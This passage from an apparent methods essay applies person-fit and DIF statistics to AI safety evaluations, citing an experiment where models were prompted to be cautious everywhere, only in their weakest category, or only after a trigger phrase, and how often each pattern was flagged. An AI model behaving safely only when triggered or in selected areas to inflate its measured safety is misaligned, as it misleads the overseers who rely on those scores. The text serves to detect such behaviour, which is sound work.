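Person-fit statistics can detect unusual patterns in a single model's answers, without a "before" run. A common one, l_z, takes the log-likelihood of the answers at the model's estimated θ, subtracts the value expected at that θ, and divides by the standard deviation. A strongly negative value means the pattern is improbable for any model at that level.

Suppose we expect a model to answer each of ten easy prompts harmfully 80% of the time and each of ten hard prompts harmfully 20% of the time. Eight harmful answers to the easy prompts and two to the hard ones would be an ordinary result. If the model instead gave two harmful answers to the easy prompts and eight to the hard ones, its total would be the same, and so would its estimated θ if the prompts discriminate equally well, but this result is about 17 million times less likely.

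Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on 196 HarmBench prompts, as part of their experiment with cautious system prompts. Some of these applied to every item, some only to the category where the model was weakest, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the cut-off so that it would also flag 10% of ordinary models.

| Where the model was cautious | Change in estimated θ | Runs flagged by person-fit |
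|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | +1.69 (median) | 35% |
| In its weakest category | +0.24 to +0.35 | 90% |
| After a trigger phrase | +0.24 to +0.35 | 97% |

Here a higher θ means a safer model. A model that is cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary model with stricter standards, so its answers usually fit the expected pattern. Selective caution changed θ only slightly, about as much as the keyword training in the opening example did, but it produced refusals and harmful answers on questions where they were unlikely. These models were prompted rather than trained to be cautious, and the effects of training might be harder to detect.

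The method loses most of its power when nearly all answers agree. On the same 20 prompts, a model whose propensity is four logits lower has a 47% chance of giving no harmful answers, which leaves no pattern to examine. If it gives exactly one, that answer will come from a hard prompt about 6% of the time by chance alone, so even the most surprising result is weak evidence. Items on which all models agree don't help either, because researchers usually drop them during calibration.

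Person-fit statistics would not detect the keyword training if all 100 prompts were equally difficult, because every arrangement of 8 harmful answers would be equally likely, including one that avoids all the keyword prompts. Researchers who have answers from before the training should compare them directly with the answers from after it.

### Is invariance too much to ask?

Many interventions are supposed to change some behaviours more than others. A filter for requests about weapons should not affect flattery, so finding no change in flattery would not mean the measurement had failed. Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues found similarly uneven effects in 24 trials of antidepressants. The drugs reduced depression on average, but their effects on the 17 items of the rating scale varied almost as much as the average effect. The largest effects were mostly on six items, including low mood and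 guilt, which helps show what the drugs do.

Research on school tests supports the same conclusion. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) trained language models to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 test questions, then identified the words that influenced the predictions. Many of these words belonged to minor topics that the test's designers had included on purpose. Deleting every question with DIF would therefore have removed some of the content the test was meant to measure.

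So the objection is right that uneven effects are not a defect in themselves. Researchers need invariance only to claim that an intervention changed a general propensity by the amount the total score suggests. Without it, they can still truthfully report that harm fell from 10% to 8% on this set of prompts, though it is more useful to report a fall from 10% to 0% on the keyword prompts and no clear change on the others.

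Even that does not show what the model learned. It may now refuse requests about bombs, or only requests that contain the word "bomb". DIF statistics cannot distinguish these two cases, but researchers could do so by rewriting the 20 keyword prompts without the keywords and collecting ten answers to each. Almost none of the 200 answers should be harmful if the model learned to refuse the subject, compared with about 20 if it learned to react to the keywords. Researchers could also test whether the model now refuses harmless prompts that contain the keywords, such as a question about bath bombs.
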